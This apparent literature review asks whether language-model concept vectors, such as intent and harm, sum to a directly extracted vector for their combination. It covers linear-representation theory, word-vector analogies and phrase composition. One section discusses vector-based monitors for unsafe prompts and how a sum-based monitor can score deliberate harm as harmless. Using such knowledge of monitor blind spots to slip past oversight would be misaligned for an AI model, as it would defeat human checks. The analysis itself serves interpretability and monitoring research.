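# Do concept vectors in language models add up? Testing vector arithmetic against directly extracted concepts

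## What is a concept vector, and what would it mean for two of them to add up?

A concept vector is a list of numbers that researchers take to represent a human concept, such as harm or truth, inside a language model. Researchers use concept vectors to detect a concept while a model processes text, and to push the model's output toward or away from that concept. Most of these vectors represent a single concept, but many concepts people care about have parts. Intent to harm, for example, has at least two, intent and harm. The vectors for intent and harm would add up if their sum were close to the vector for intent to harm. No published study appears to have made this exact comparison, so the evidence has to come from similar cases, and the terms need to be defined precisely enough to apply across them.

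### From text to a harm vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token's vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so a later layer can remove earlier content only by adding its negative. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

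An activation is a point in a space, so activations can be averaged and the averages subtracted. The usual way to get a concept vector is to record activations at the same layer and token position for texts with the concept and texts without it, then subtract the mean for texts without the concept from the mean for texts with it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, write this difference in means as μ⁺ − μ⁻ and use it to find a direction for the truth of simple factual statements.

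A vector for harm can be computed from pairs of sentences such as "By accident, Ana spilled cool water on Ben's hand" and the same sentence with boiling water. Suppose the residual stream had only three dimensions, and its activations over many such pairs averaged (2, 1, 0) for the harmless sentences and (2, 4, 1) for the harmful ones. Subtracting the first average from the second would give the harm vector, (0, 3, 1). Ana, Ben and the water appear in both sentences, so their contributions cancel. The difference in heat does not cancel, so a vector from this one kind of pair would represent hot water as much as harm. A usable dataset therefore needs other harms as well, such as falls, thefts and poisonings.

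Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, extracted a harm vector from three open chat models of seven to eight billion parameters. They subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones, at the last token of the user's instruction. They then gave the models harmless instructions followed by a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. Adding the vector to the activations moved the answers toward yes. Much the same method gave a vector that behaved as a refusal vector when applied at the last token of the whole input, a few formatting tokens later, where the activations grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

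Other choices in the recipe are easy to miss. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) sorts its examples by the label the model predicts, though most readers would assume it uses the correct label. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) rescales every vector to length one. Rescaling doesn't change a single vector's direction, but it can change the direction of a sum. For example, if two perpendicular vectors have lengths 3 and 1, their sum lies about 18 degrees from the longer one, but 45 degrees from it after both are rescaled.

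### Two concepts, four averages

Testing whether two concept vectors add up requires texts that vary the two concepts independently. For intent and harm, this gives a two-by-two grid. We write m for the mean activation in each cell, followed by one digit for intent and a second for harm.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **By accident** | m00: by accident, Ana spilled cool water on Ben's hand | m01: by accident, Ana spilled boiling water on Ben's hand |
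| **On purpose** | m10: on purpose, Ana spilled cool water on Ben's hand | m11: on purpose, Ana spilled boiling water on Ben's hand |

The component vectors are m10 − m00 for intent and m01 − m00 for harm, and their sum is the composed vector. The direct vector, extracted from examples of the composed concept itself, is m11 − m00. Subtracting both components from the direct vector leaves

(m11 − m00) − (m10 − m00) − (m01 − m00) = m11 − m10 − m01 + m00.

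This remainder is the interaction vector. It is zero exactly when the direct vector equals the sum, or equivalently when m11 − m10 = m01 − m00. This means that going from cool water to boiling water moves the average activation by the same amount, in the same direction, whether or not Ana meant to do it. The four averages then form a parallelogram.

Readers may know this equation as king − man + woman = queen. If man is m00, king is m10, woman is m01 and queen is m11, a zero interaction vector gives m10 − m00 + m01 = m11. The relation became well known in 2013 from the word vectors of earlier neural language models, and its accuracy depends heavily on the words chosen. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to activations recorded from a language model. For intent and harm, each corner is an average over sentences, taken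 at a token where the model has already processed the whole sentence. The two concepts have therefore had more opportunity to affect each other than in a fixed list of word vectors.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured interactions of this kind in six pretrained transformers, though for grammar. They crossed 78 words with word classes (*walk* as a noun, *walk* as a verb, and so on) and wrote the average for each combination as the sum of a grand mean, a word effect, a class effect and an interaction. In a two-by-two table, their interaction term is a quarter of the interaction vector above, up to sign, because they measure from the centre of the table rather than from one corner. They split the data in half and counted only what was consistent across both halves, so that they wouldn't mistake sampling noise for interaction.

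At the embedding layer, before the model has processed any context, the interaction made up less than 1% of the structure. By the deepest layer it had risen to between about 10% and 25% for noun against verb, while the class effect accounted for 4% to 8%. So, measured by squared length, more of the change from noun to verb was specific to each word than shared across words. For subject against object the interaction was smaller, roughly 5% to 9%. These models have at most 1.4 billion parameters and the categories are grammatical, so we can infer little about harm from these percentages. They are still a reason not to expect exact addition by default, and to focus instead on how large the interaction is relative to the components.

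The definitions also depend on a common baseline, which ordinary datasets rarely supply. Suppose that a share p of the harmful texts describe deliberate acts, and a share q of the harmless ones. The difference in means for harm then works out as

harm vector + (p − q) × intent vector + p × interaction vector,

where the terms on the right are those of the two-by-two scheme. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.5, the supposed harm vector already contains four tenths of an intent vector, and adding a separate intent vector counts intent twice. Collections of harmful requests to chatbots probably have this problem, since people who ask for help with a crime usually mean something by it. The direct vector has its own version of the trouble. If its negative examples are all accidental harms, the calculation gives m11 − m01, and under exact addition that is simply the intent vector.

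### Three claims that all go by the name linear

People who expect concept vectors to add usually appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects, three of which matter here.

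- **Displacement.** Changing a concept moves the activation by a roughly constant vector v, whatever the rest of the text contains.
- **Decoding.** A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, recovers whether the concept is present.
- **Sum of features.** An activation h equals a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of feature directions, h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … . Yao and colleagues label this the superposition formulation, after the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, on directions that cannot all be perpendicular.

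A probe and a displacement are both arrays of the same length, but they change differently when activation space is rescaled. If one axis is stretched tenfold, a displacement grows tenfold along that axis, while the probe's weight there must shrink to a tenth to give the same reading. Marks and Tegmark describe a practical case in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature varies along another that is not perpendicular to it. Logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe, tilts the probe to reduce interference from the unrelated feature, so the probe no longer points along truth, although the difference in means still does. Adding the weights of two probes is therefore a different operation from adding two displacements, and success at one is weak evidence about the other.

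Concept vectors add up only if the displacement claim holds in a strict form, where the harm displacement keeps both its direction and its length when intent changes. The intent displacement must then also stay the same when harm changes, because the two conditions are rearrangements of one equation. If researchers established this across all four cells, the direct vector would equal the sum by definition. They usually state and test a weaker claim.

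Some definitions of linear representation are too weak to guarantee that concept vectors add up, because they constrain the vectors' direction but not their length. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) requires pairs of inputs that differ in one concept to give approximately parallel difference vectors. The formal definition in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) requires each difference to be some positive multiple of one unit vector u. Suppose harm moves the average activation by u in accidents and by 3u in deliberate acts. This satisfies the definition exactly, yet the interaction vector is 2u. If the intent vector has length one and is perpendicular to u, the sum and the direct vector would point in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.89, but have quite different lengths.

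A displacement can also be constant across the texts tested and change on others. A harm vector might be very stable across burns, falls and floods, but these are all accidents, so m11 − m10 would still be unmeasured. Marks and Tegmark found such a change for truth in LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023. At layer 12, the axis separating true from false statements about cities was nearly perpendicular to the axis for the same statements with "not" inserted. The two axes pointed in opposite directions in earlier layers and lined up in later ones, so addition can fail in one layer and work a few layers later. If the displacement flips exactly, from t to −t, the interaction vector is −2t, twice as long as the original displacement.

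The other two claims allow even larger departures from addition. Let the four averages be m00 = (0, 0, 0), m10 = (1, 0, 0), m01 = (0, 1, 0) and m11 = (1, 1, 5). A probe on the first entry recovers intent without error, and a probe on the second recovers harm. Each activation is also a sum of feature directions, provided that the third axis counts as a feature for something like malice, active only when intent and harm occur together. Both claims are therefore true, but the interaction vector is (0, 0, 5), and the cosine between the sum, (1, 1, 0), and the direct vector, (1, 1, 5), is about 0.27. In general, the sum-of-features claim yields addition only if the coefficients x₁, x₂ and so on add across the four cells, which the claim does not require.

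Networks can develop interactions even when the world they learn from is additive. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages with no built-in interaction. Networks with a standard nonlinearity still developed one in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance at the detection threshold used, although the interaction was typically tiny. Purely linear networks cannot produce an interaction from additive inputs.

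### What a claim of addition has to name

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count about 612 papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, up from five at the end of 2022. They complain that most of these papers rely on a version nobody could refute. The strong version, that all features are linear directions, has counterexamples. For instance, models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are linear directions, can't be refuted because any counterexample can be dismissed as not one of the features meant. To test a third, causal version, researchers take pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept and check whether the pairs' differences share a subspace, whether a probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it.

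Lee and colleagues propose that every such claim name the model, the layer or other location, the feature and the dataset. One of their examples shows how much the feature matters. Researchers trained probes on a model of the board game Othello, and the probes were only 62% to 75% accurate at telling black stones from white, but 99% accurate at telling the player's stones from the opponent's. The layer matters too, because the main theoretical results concern the last layer and do not justify assumptions about the middle layers, where most researchers extract their vectors.

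They also say that a claim should state whether it concerns the formation of a representation (a linear map can recover the feature within a stated error) or its use (intervening on the representation changes the output as the feature would). This is sensible, but a formation claim is about decoding. Linear maps could recover intent, harm and intent to harm from the same layer of the same model, and we still wouldn't know whether the vectors for the first two add up to the vector for the third. A testable claim of addition needs its own condition, for example that in a given model, at a given layer and token position, over a given set of short narratives, the interaction vector is at most a tenth as long as the direct vector.

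Whether addition is exact does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but how nearly it holds does. In Yao and colleagues' terms, a zero interaction vector stays zero if one stretches, rotates or shifts the whole activation space, because the shift cancels across the four corners. A nonzero interaction vector can look large or small beside the direct vector, depending on how one scales the axes.

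### Why the answer matters

Adding concept vectors would be useful mostly for monitoring. Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness representation into a detector for unsafe prompts, called Latent Guard, and report that it performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained for the same task. Such a detector needs examples of what it detects. Texts about intent and texts about harm are plentiful, but examples of a model forming an intent to harm somebody may be rare or hard to label. If concept vectors add up, one can build a detector for intent to harm from the vectors for intent and harm, without any examples of the combination. This becomes more useful as the number of concepts grows, since fifty vectors would cover 1,225 pairs.

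In the simplest case, the components are perpendicular and of length one, and the monitor takes the dot product of each activation with their sum. Under exact addition, the four cells score 0, 1, 1 and 2, so a threshold of 1.5 separates intent to harm from the other three. The scores are the same in the example with a malice axis, so the monitor still works, although it doesn't use that axis, where the composed concept stands out most. But if intent reverses the harm displacement, as "not" did for truth in some layers, m11 moves to (1, −1) on the intent and harm axes and scores 0, the same as a harmless accident.

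Even with exact addition, the monitor would still make some errors. An accident twice as harmful as the average one would score 2, the same as a deliberate act of ordinary harm, because the sum doesn't show how much each reading contributed. The monitor also can't determine whether the intent and the harm belong to the same act, which is known as the binding problem.

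## Why might concepts add in a language model at all?

We might expect the vector for intent to harm to be close to the sum of two other vectors mainly because of the model's last step, which turns its final activation into probabilities for the next word. Nothing in a transformer's design requires the vector to equal that sum.

### Adding vectors multiplies probabilities

The model stores an output vector u_w for every word w in its vocabulary (strictly, for every token). To predict the next word, it takes the dot product of the final activation h with each u_w, exponentiates these scores, and divides by their total so that the results sum to one. This function is the softmax:

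P(w) = exp(h · u_w) / (sum of exp(h · u_x) over all words x)

Adding a vector v to h changes the numerator to exp((h + v) · u_w), which equals exp(h · u_w) × exp(v · u_w). The denominator also changes, but it is the same for every word, so it cancels in the ratio P(w)/P(w′). That ratio is therefore multiplied by exp(v · (u_w − u_w′)), regardless of the preceding text. Adding the sum of two vectors multiplies the ratio by the product of their separate factors.

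Suppose a story describes Ana spilling water on Ben, then continues "Ben called her", and the next word could be "cruel" or "clumsy". If adding the intent vector multiplies the probability of "cruel" relative to "clumsy" by 4, and adding the harm vector multiplies it by 5, then adding both multiplies it by 20. If "cruel" was a tenth as likely as "clumsy" before, it is now twice as likely.

The direct vector comes from stories in which Ana spilled boiling water on purpose, and these might raise the ratio a hundredfold instead. The extra factor of five then belongs to the interaction vector, whose dot product with u_cruel − u_clumsy is ln 5, or about 1.6. In general, let R be the ratio of two words' probabilities in each cell of the two-by-two grid (with many stories per cell, a geometric mean). Then

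interaction vector · (u_w − u_w′) = ln [(R11 × R00) / (R10 × R01)].

If the differences between output vectors span the activation space, the interaction vector is zero exactly when the fraction equals one for every pair of words. These differences almost certainly span the space, because there are tens of thousands of words and only a few thousand dimensions.

The same condition can be stated in terms of how likely the concepts are given the next word. The fraction equals one if intent and harm are independent given the next word, so that once you know the word, learning the intent tells you nothing more about the harm. A slightly weaker condition is enough, which is that the odds ratio between intent and harm is the same whichever word comes next. So a general tendency for deliberate acts to do more damage than accidents causes no interaction by itself. A word like "murder" does cause one,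 because it fits the combination of intent and harm far better than its fit with either concept alone would predict.

This algebra is exact only for the vector that enters the dot product. Most transformers rescale the residual stream just before that step, so the algebra is only approximate for a vector added before the rescaling.

### Explanations from word co-occurrence

Researchers faced a similar puzzle with the older word vectors behind king − man + woman = queen, since nobody had trained those vectors to solve analogies. Word2vec, a method for making such vectors, learns from pairs of words that occur near each other. At its optimum, the dot product of a word's vector and a context word's vector equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. PMI is the logarithm of how many times more often the words occur together than chance would predict. The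 logarithm again turns products into sums.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) lists two observations that any explanation has to cover. Analogies are more accurate when researchers build the vectors from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the logarithm of a co-occurrence ratio, than when they use the ratio itself. Analogies also still hold when researchers remove the word pairs that exemplify them, such as man and woman or king and queen, from the training text. The additive pattern must therefore come from broader statistics than those pairs.

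Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, explained the link between word vectors and PMI with a model of how text is generated. A topic vector c drifts slowly through space, and at each step the model emits word w with probability proportional to exp(c · v_w), the softmax form. Because c barely moves between neighbouring words, the probability of two words in a row is proportional to exp(c · (v_w + v_w′)). Averaging over all topics then makes PMI approximately proportional to the dot product of the two word vectors. The derivation assumes that word vectors spread evenly in all directions and that neighbouring words are independent given the topic. The second assumption builds part of the additivity into the model. Arora and colleagues note that even within the model, the error in PMI can be as large as the main term.

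Others tried to explain sums such as "man" + "royal" = "king" directly. Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, justified them by assuming that all words are equally frequent, but in real text a few words are very common and most are rare. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2018) explained analogies using a shifted version of PMI, which requires certain probability ratios to match. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) objects that the shifted quantity is unmotivated and that the proof infers a parallelogram from opposite sides of equal length, which isn't enough in more than two dimensions. It also criticizes Arora and colleagues for assuming that a word's target vector and context vector are identical, which would require a property that PMI tables from typical text do not have.

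Allen and Hospedales' own account does not assume additivity, and instead writes out what is missing from it. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, gives the core of it as an identity. For two words a and b that appear together, and any context word c,

PMI({a, b}, c) = PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) + Δ_c.

The remainder Δ_c compares how strongly a and b depend on each other near c with how strongly they depend on each other overall. Suppose a and b each appear in 10% of text windows and together in 1%, as they would if independent. In windows that contain c, each appears in 30% and both appear in 27%. Then a and b each make c three times as likely, so addition predicts that the pair makes c nine times as likely, but the pair makes it 27 times as likely. Δ_c is the logarithm of the factor of three between the predicted and actual values. The remainders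 for all context words together form a vector, which is the closest thing in this older literature to an interaction vector.

A second error appears when a single word stands in for the pair. "King" may turn up in different contexts from those where "man" and "royal" occur together, and Allen and Hospedales call this difference the paraphrase error. The same problem would arise if researchers compared a vector extracted directly from texts about malice with the sum of the vectors for intent and harm. Malice may not mean quite the same as intent plus harm, and the mismatch would look like a failure of addition. Allen and Hospedales also have to assume that compressing the PMI table into word vectors of a few hundred dimensions roughly preserves sums. Compression can also hide errors, because a word's vector may land near a sum even though the word does not paraphrase the pair.

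### Concepts that can vary separately

These theories describe one fixed vector per word. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) extends the question to language models. There, a context has a vector (the final activation) and each candidate next word has an output vector. The paper defines a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as king and queen for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable because king, queen, roi and reine all exist. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not causally separable, since a word can't undergo both.

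They prove that if a context vector represents a concept in their sense, adding it raises the probability of that concept without changing the probability of any causally separable concept. In LLaMA-2 7B, they added a male-to-female vector to the context "Long live the". This made "queen" the most likely next word, and when they added the largest amount of the vector, "king" fell out of the top five. In another test, the vector changed the odds of "queen" against "king" but not the odds of "King" against "king".

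A sum of two such vectors would then change both concepts, each by its own amount. The direct vector may still differ from the sum, because the definition constrains only the direction of each step, not its length. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) therefore lists additive decomposition separately from shared directions, which it treats as the weaker property.

Park and colleagues also asked when two concept vectors count as perpendicular. Training doesn't settle this, since one can stretch the output vectors, undo the stretch in the context vectors, and leave every probability unchanged. They therefore define a causal inner product, a replacement for the ordinary dot product under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. To estimate it, they assume that in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the readings for two separable concepts are uncorrelated. This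 leads to the formula

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b,

where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. The assumption leaves some freedom in the formula, and they picked the simplest version. Of 27 concepts they tested in LLaMA-2, all but one (the relation of a thing to its parts) had a consistent direction. Most pairs of concepts came out nearly perpendicular, with exceptions among related ones such as pairs of languages.

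The near-perpendicularity is weaker evidence than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that it appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Lee and colleagues point out that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that the covariance correction can produce the same result without any causal separability. Perpendicular components can also interact, as intent and harm did in the example with a separate malice axis.

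Rescaling, however, cannot create or remove exact addition. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes a related 2024 theorem about different models that have the same output probabilities. Under certain conditions, a linear property of this kind holds either in all of them or in none.

Intent and harm only partly fit the definition. An event can have any combination of the two, present or absent, but few pairs of single words differ only in intent. "Dropped" and "threw" come close, though they also describe different movements. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes both problems more generally, noting that a concept like truthfulness has no specific word pairs and that one pair can express several concepts.

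### Why training might favour shared directions

Park and colleagues describe what linear concepts would look like but don't explain why a model would learn them. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, by Jiang and colleagues, offers two reasons. It models each word as a list of yes-or-no concepts, some of which are fixed by the context. For instance, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open.

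One reason is statistical. Suppose that, in each context that leaves gender open, the model's odds of male against female don't depend on the other concepts. Then the vector differences between male and female words must be parallel, at least within the part of the space that such contexts span. The condition holds when the concepts are independent, though Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict for language in general.

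Their other reason comes from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training. After a context that fixes gender as female, "king" should have a probability close to zero. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training keeps lengthening the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" to bring the probability closer. The direction of this difference settles on the one that separates female contexts from male ones by the widest margin. The same separation problem applies to "woman" and "man", so their difference comes to point the same way. The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem.

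In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, context vectors matched word vectors for the same concept better than those for other concepts, but much less closely than in the simulations.

Whether concepts add depends on which contexts occur in training. In an example with three concepts, Jiang and colleagues trained only on contexts that fix the first or the second, and the direction of the second then depended on the value of the first. Training on a wider range of contexts removed this dependence. If the first concept is intent and the second is harm, such an interaction means that the harm displacement differs between accidents and deliberate acts. So even where the theory favours linear structure, training on text that rarely presents harm apart from intent could leave the two entangled.

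### A stricter condition from image models

Two groups who work on images state the conditions for addition more directly. Wang, Gui and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*. They represent a prompt by its score, the gradient of the log probability of an image with respect to the image. If one part of the image depends only on style and another only on content, the probability is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and so is the score. Wang and colleagues prove that the score, measured against a baseline, then adds across the two concepts.

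Wang and colleagues also call this condition causal separability, but it is stricter than Park and colleagues' version. For example, species (deer or human) and sex meet the weaker condition because all four combinations exist. They fail the stricter one because male deer have antlers and men do not, so no part of the image shows sex independently of species. When Wang and colleagues tried this case, their method failed as predicted.

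They also found a better way to combine concepts than plain addition, even where the theory applies. Their method, concept algebra, replaces the style component of the original prompt's score with the style component of another prompt's score. They compared it with adding the style prompt's whole score and with asking for the combination in words. Across 49 unlikely pairings, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting, ten raters consistently preferred the pictures from concept algebra. Adding the whole score of a style prompt also adds whatever else that prompt expresses, much as a harm vector extracted from mostly deliberate harms also contains some intent.

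Trager, Perera and colleagues, in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, worked with CLIP, a model that assigns vectors to both texts and images and scores how well they match. They take phrases built from separate factors, for example {blue, red, green} × {bike, house}. They then look for "ideal words", one vector per colour and one per object, such that

vector of a phrase ≈ overall mean + colour vector + object vector.

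Averaging gives the best approximation. The ideal word for green is the mean over the green phrases minus the overall mean, so it differs from CLIP's vector for the word "green" alone. A phrase like "green house" can distort the average because it has a meaning of its own, and Trager and colleagues suggest giving such phrases a different weight.

They prove that the decomposition is exact if and only if the factors are conditionally independent given any image, under the model's own probabilities. This matches the softmax condition above, with images in place of next words. Labelling requires only a weaker condition. If the most likely colour in an image doesn't depend on which object is assumed, and the most likely object doesn't depend on which colour is assumed, the ideal words pick the same label as the original phrases. Addition can therefore work for classification even when it describes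 the vectors poorly, as it did for the monitor in the malice example.

Ideal words can make a test of addition misleading, though. In the two-by-two grid, the intent vector built from ideal words is the average of m10 − m00 and m11 − m01, which equals the component vector for intent plus half the interaction vector. The harm vector contains the other half, so their sum is exactly m11 − m00, however large the interaction is. A researcher who averages each component over both levels of the other concept will therefore find perfect agreement with the direct vector in any model. The interaction appears only as an error in reconstructing the individual cells.

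### From the last layer to the middle

These proofs about language models concern only the final activation, while most concept vectors come from middle layers. A vector added at a middle layer stays in the residual stream, so it still contributes v · u_w directly to each word's score. But it also changes the outputs of the later layers. These layers are nonlinear, so the change caused by two vectors together can differ from the sum of the changes caused by each alone. The twentyfold ratio in the example is then an approximation of unknown accuracy.

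The theory also fails to predict where linear structure is clearest. Lee and colleagues list this as an open problem, noting that probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, while counterexamples to linearity have turned up most often in the last layer. Co-occurrence may be a partial explanation. Lee and colleagues report that Merullo and colleagues found linear relations in two open language models for pairs that often appear together in training text, such as countries and capitals, but none for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. This is a correlation, but it suggests that word statistics still matter inside a transformer.

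### Do intent and harm act independently?

For many words, the effects of the two concepts probably add, or nearly add. Whether "burned" comes next depends mostly on the temperature of the water, and whether "accidentally" comes next depends mostly on what Ana meant to do, so words like these contribute little to the interaction.

Other words depend on the combination. "Cruel", "assault" and "revenge" fit deliberate harm much better than the separate effects of intent and harm would suggest, so they push the fraction in the softmax formula above one. "Apologised" probably pushes it below one, because boiling water raises the chance of an apology much more after an accident than after an attack. Deliberate harm is like the male deer because it involves motive, blame and punishment more than either a harmless prank or an accident does.

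So exact addition is unlikely for intent and harm at the last layer, though the interaction could still be small compared with the two components. Its size at that layer should also depend on the token at which researchers record the activation. The last layer's activation is mainly used to predict the next word, so the interaction could be large after "Ben called her", where "cruel" and "clumsy" are both plausible next words, and close to zero in the middle of a phrase that allows only one continuation.

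## Do the vectors of words add up to the vectors of phrases?

Theory does not determine how large the interaction between two concepts is, so researchers have to measure it. They have done this longest with short phrases. "Red car" has two obvious parts and appears often in ordinary text, so one can extract a vector for the whole phrase and compare it with the sum of the vectors for "red" and "car". In most of these comparisons, the sum is fairly close to the phrase's vector, but much of the similarity may come from the words that the phrase and the sum have in common.

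### Vectors made from word counts

Before neural language models, researchers represented a word by counting the other words that occur near it. Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, compared ways of combining such vectors. In their made-up example, the entries count how often a word occurs near "animal", "stable", "village", "gallop" and "jockey". The vector for "horse" is (0, 6, 2, 10, 4) and the vector for "run" is (1, 8, 4, 4, 0). To represent the combination, their additive model adds the entries, which gives (1, 14, 6, 14, 4), and their multiplicative model multiplies them, which gives (0, 48, 8, 40, 0).

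Multiplication emphasises what the two words have in common, here "stable" and "gallop". Mitchell and Lapata find this more appealing than addition, which combines all the contents of both words. But a zero in either word's vector makes that entry of the product zero, as happened with "animal" and "jockey".

The test used verbs whose meaning depends on the subject. For example, a good rule should put "the fire glowed" closer to "burned" than to "beamed", and do the reverse for "the face glowed". Forty-nine volunteers rated how similar such sentences were, and the multiplicative models matched their ratings better than the additive ones. The volunteers agreed only moderately with each other, with an average correlation of 0.40, so no rule could have matched their ratings very closely.

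This result is weaker evidence against addition than it seems. If each entry is a co-occurrence ratio, multiplying the entries is the same as adding their logarithms, which are PMI values. So the same model can be multiplicative or additive, depending on whether its entries are ratios or logarithms.

Both simple models ignore word order, so they give "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" the same vector.

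### Predicting the vector of a phrase

Mitchell and Lapata compared their composed vectors with human ratings. Baroni and Zamparelli (2010), in *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, compared theirs with vectors extracted directly from text. This makes their study the closest early counterpart to a test of intent to harm. They paired 36 adjectives with 1,420 nouns and kept the 26,440 combinations that occurred in a sample of their text. To extract a vector for each phrase, they treated the phrase as a single word, counted how often other words appeared in the same sentence across a collection of 2.8 billion words, and compressed the counts to 300 dimensions.

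For the additive prediction, they rescaled the adjective and noun vectors to length one and summed them. Addition worked much less well without the rescaling. Their own method replaces each adjective's vector with a matrix that turns the vector of a noun into the vector of a phrase. To predict a phrase with "red", they fitted the matrix for "red" to all the other phrases with "red".

The difference matters because addition moves every noun vector by the same displacement. Multiplying a noun vector v by the matrix B for "red" moves it by Bv − v, which depends on the noun. Baroni and Zamparelli point out that a Ferrari is red on the outside and a watermelon on the inside. They also hoped that one matrix for "green" could move "chair" toward colour and "initiative" toward politics.

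To score a prediction, they ranked about 41,000 words and phrases by their cosine with it and noted where the actual phrase came.

| Prediction | Rank reached by the best quarter of phrases | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix for each adjective | 17 | 170 |
| Addition | 27 | 257 |
| Noun alone | 72 | 448 |
| Multiplication | 279 | 1,000 or worse |
| One pair of matrices for all adjectives | 629 | 1,000 or worse |
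| Adjective alone | 1,000 or worse | 1,000 or worse |

Addition did well for such a simple rule, since a rank of 257 is in the top 1% of the list. But the noun alone also ranked in the top 2%, so the adjective vector accounts for only part of that result. A test of intent plus harm should also measure how close the harm vector comes by itself.

The method with one pair of matrices did much worse than plain addition, even though it is more flexible. It multiplies the adjective vector by one matrix and the noun vector by the other, then adds the results. Inflexibility therefore can't be the whole explanation for its poor result, though Baroni and Zamparelli suggest that a single set of weights is too inflexible for so many adjectives. The fitting may have been the problem, because memory limits restricted training to 2,000 phrases for each prediction.

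Even with a matrix for each adjective, 27% of the predicted vectors did not have the phrase's observed vector among their 1,000 nearest neighbours. Baroni and Zamparelli blame many of these misses on the observed vectors. The predicted vector for "historical thing" was nearest to "historical reality", while the observed vector was nearest to "different today". For "special something", the predicted vector was nearest to "special thing" and the observed vector to "little animal". Rare phrases also tended to have worse ranks, which makes sense if vectors based on few occurrences are unreliable.

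They offer this only as preliminary evidence, because they showed ten random misses and judged them by intuition. Rare phrases may also be unusual combinations that the matrix really does predict badly. A vector for intent to harm extracted directly from a few dozen stories would raise the same doubt, because if it didn't match the sum, either the direct vector or the sum could be wrong.

### Phrases inside transformers

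A transformer computes a phrase's vector each time it processes the phrase. In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Liu and Neubig (2022) tested whether they could predict that vector from the vectors of the phrase's parts. They took 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with its grammar marked, and split each phrase in two. They ran the phrase and both parts separately through BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, four language models from 2018 to 2021, and recorded vectors from the last layer.

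The rule that worked best in most cases was an affine map:

phrase ≈ α × left part + β × right part + constant vector.

Here α and β are single numbers fitted to all the phrases at once. In BERT they were 12 and 20, so the prediction for "green eggs and ham" was 12 times the vector for "green eggs", plus 20 times the vector for "and ham", plus the constant. The length of the prediction doesn't matter, because Liu and Neubig scored it by cosine.

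The vectors in these models all point in nearly the same direction, so almost any two have a high cosine. In RoBERTa, the plain sum had an average cosine of 0.999 with the phrase, but so did the right part alone. Liu and Neubig corrected for this similarity by dividing each rule's average error by its error when they compared its predictions with random phrases. On that measure, the right part alone predicted phrases better than the plain sum in every model. This may be because the right part often contains most of the words, as in "in" + "the marketplace".

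Liu and Neubig also tested whether the affine map fits better when a phrase's meaning follows from its parts. Three annotators rated how well this described about 1,000 phrases, including idioms such as "devil's advocate" and ordinary phrases with the same grammatical form, such as "baker's town". The highest correlation between these ratings and the fit of the map was 0.19, in RoBERTa, and several of the others were close to zero. When they used the fit to pick the idiom out of a pair, the best model was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

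In these models, then, one can often predict a phrase's vector from its parts even when the phrase means something different. This is probably because the vector mostly reflects which words the phrase contains. Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, had already found evidence for this in five models of the same generation. They measured the cosine between the vectors of the two phrases in each pair and correlated it with people's ratings of how similar the phrases are. The correlation was strong on the full set of 3,345 pairs.

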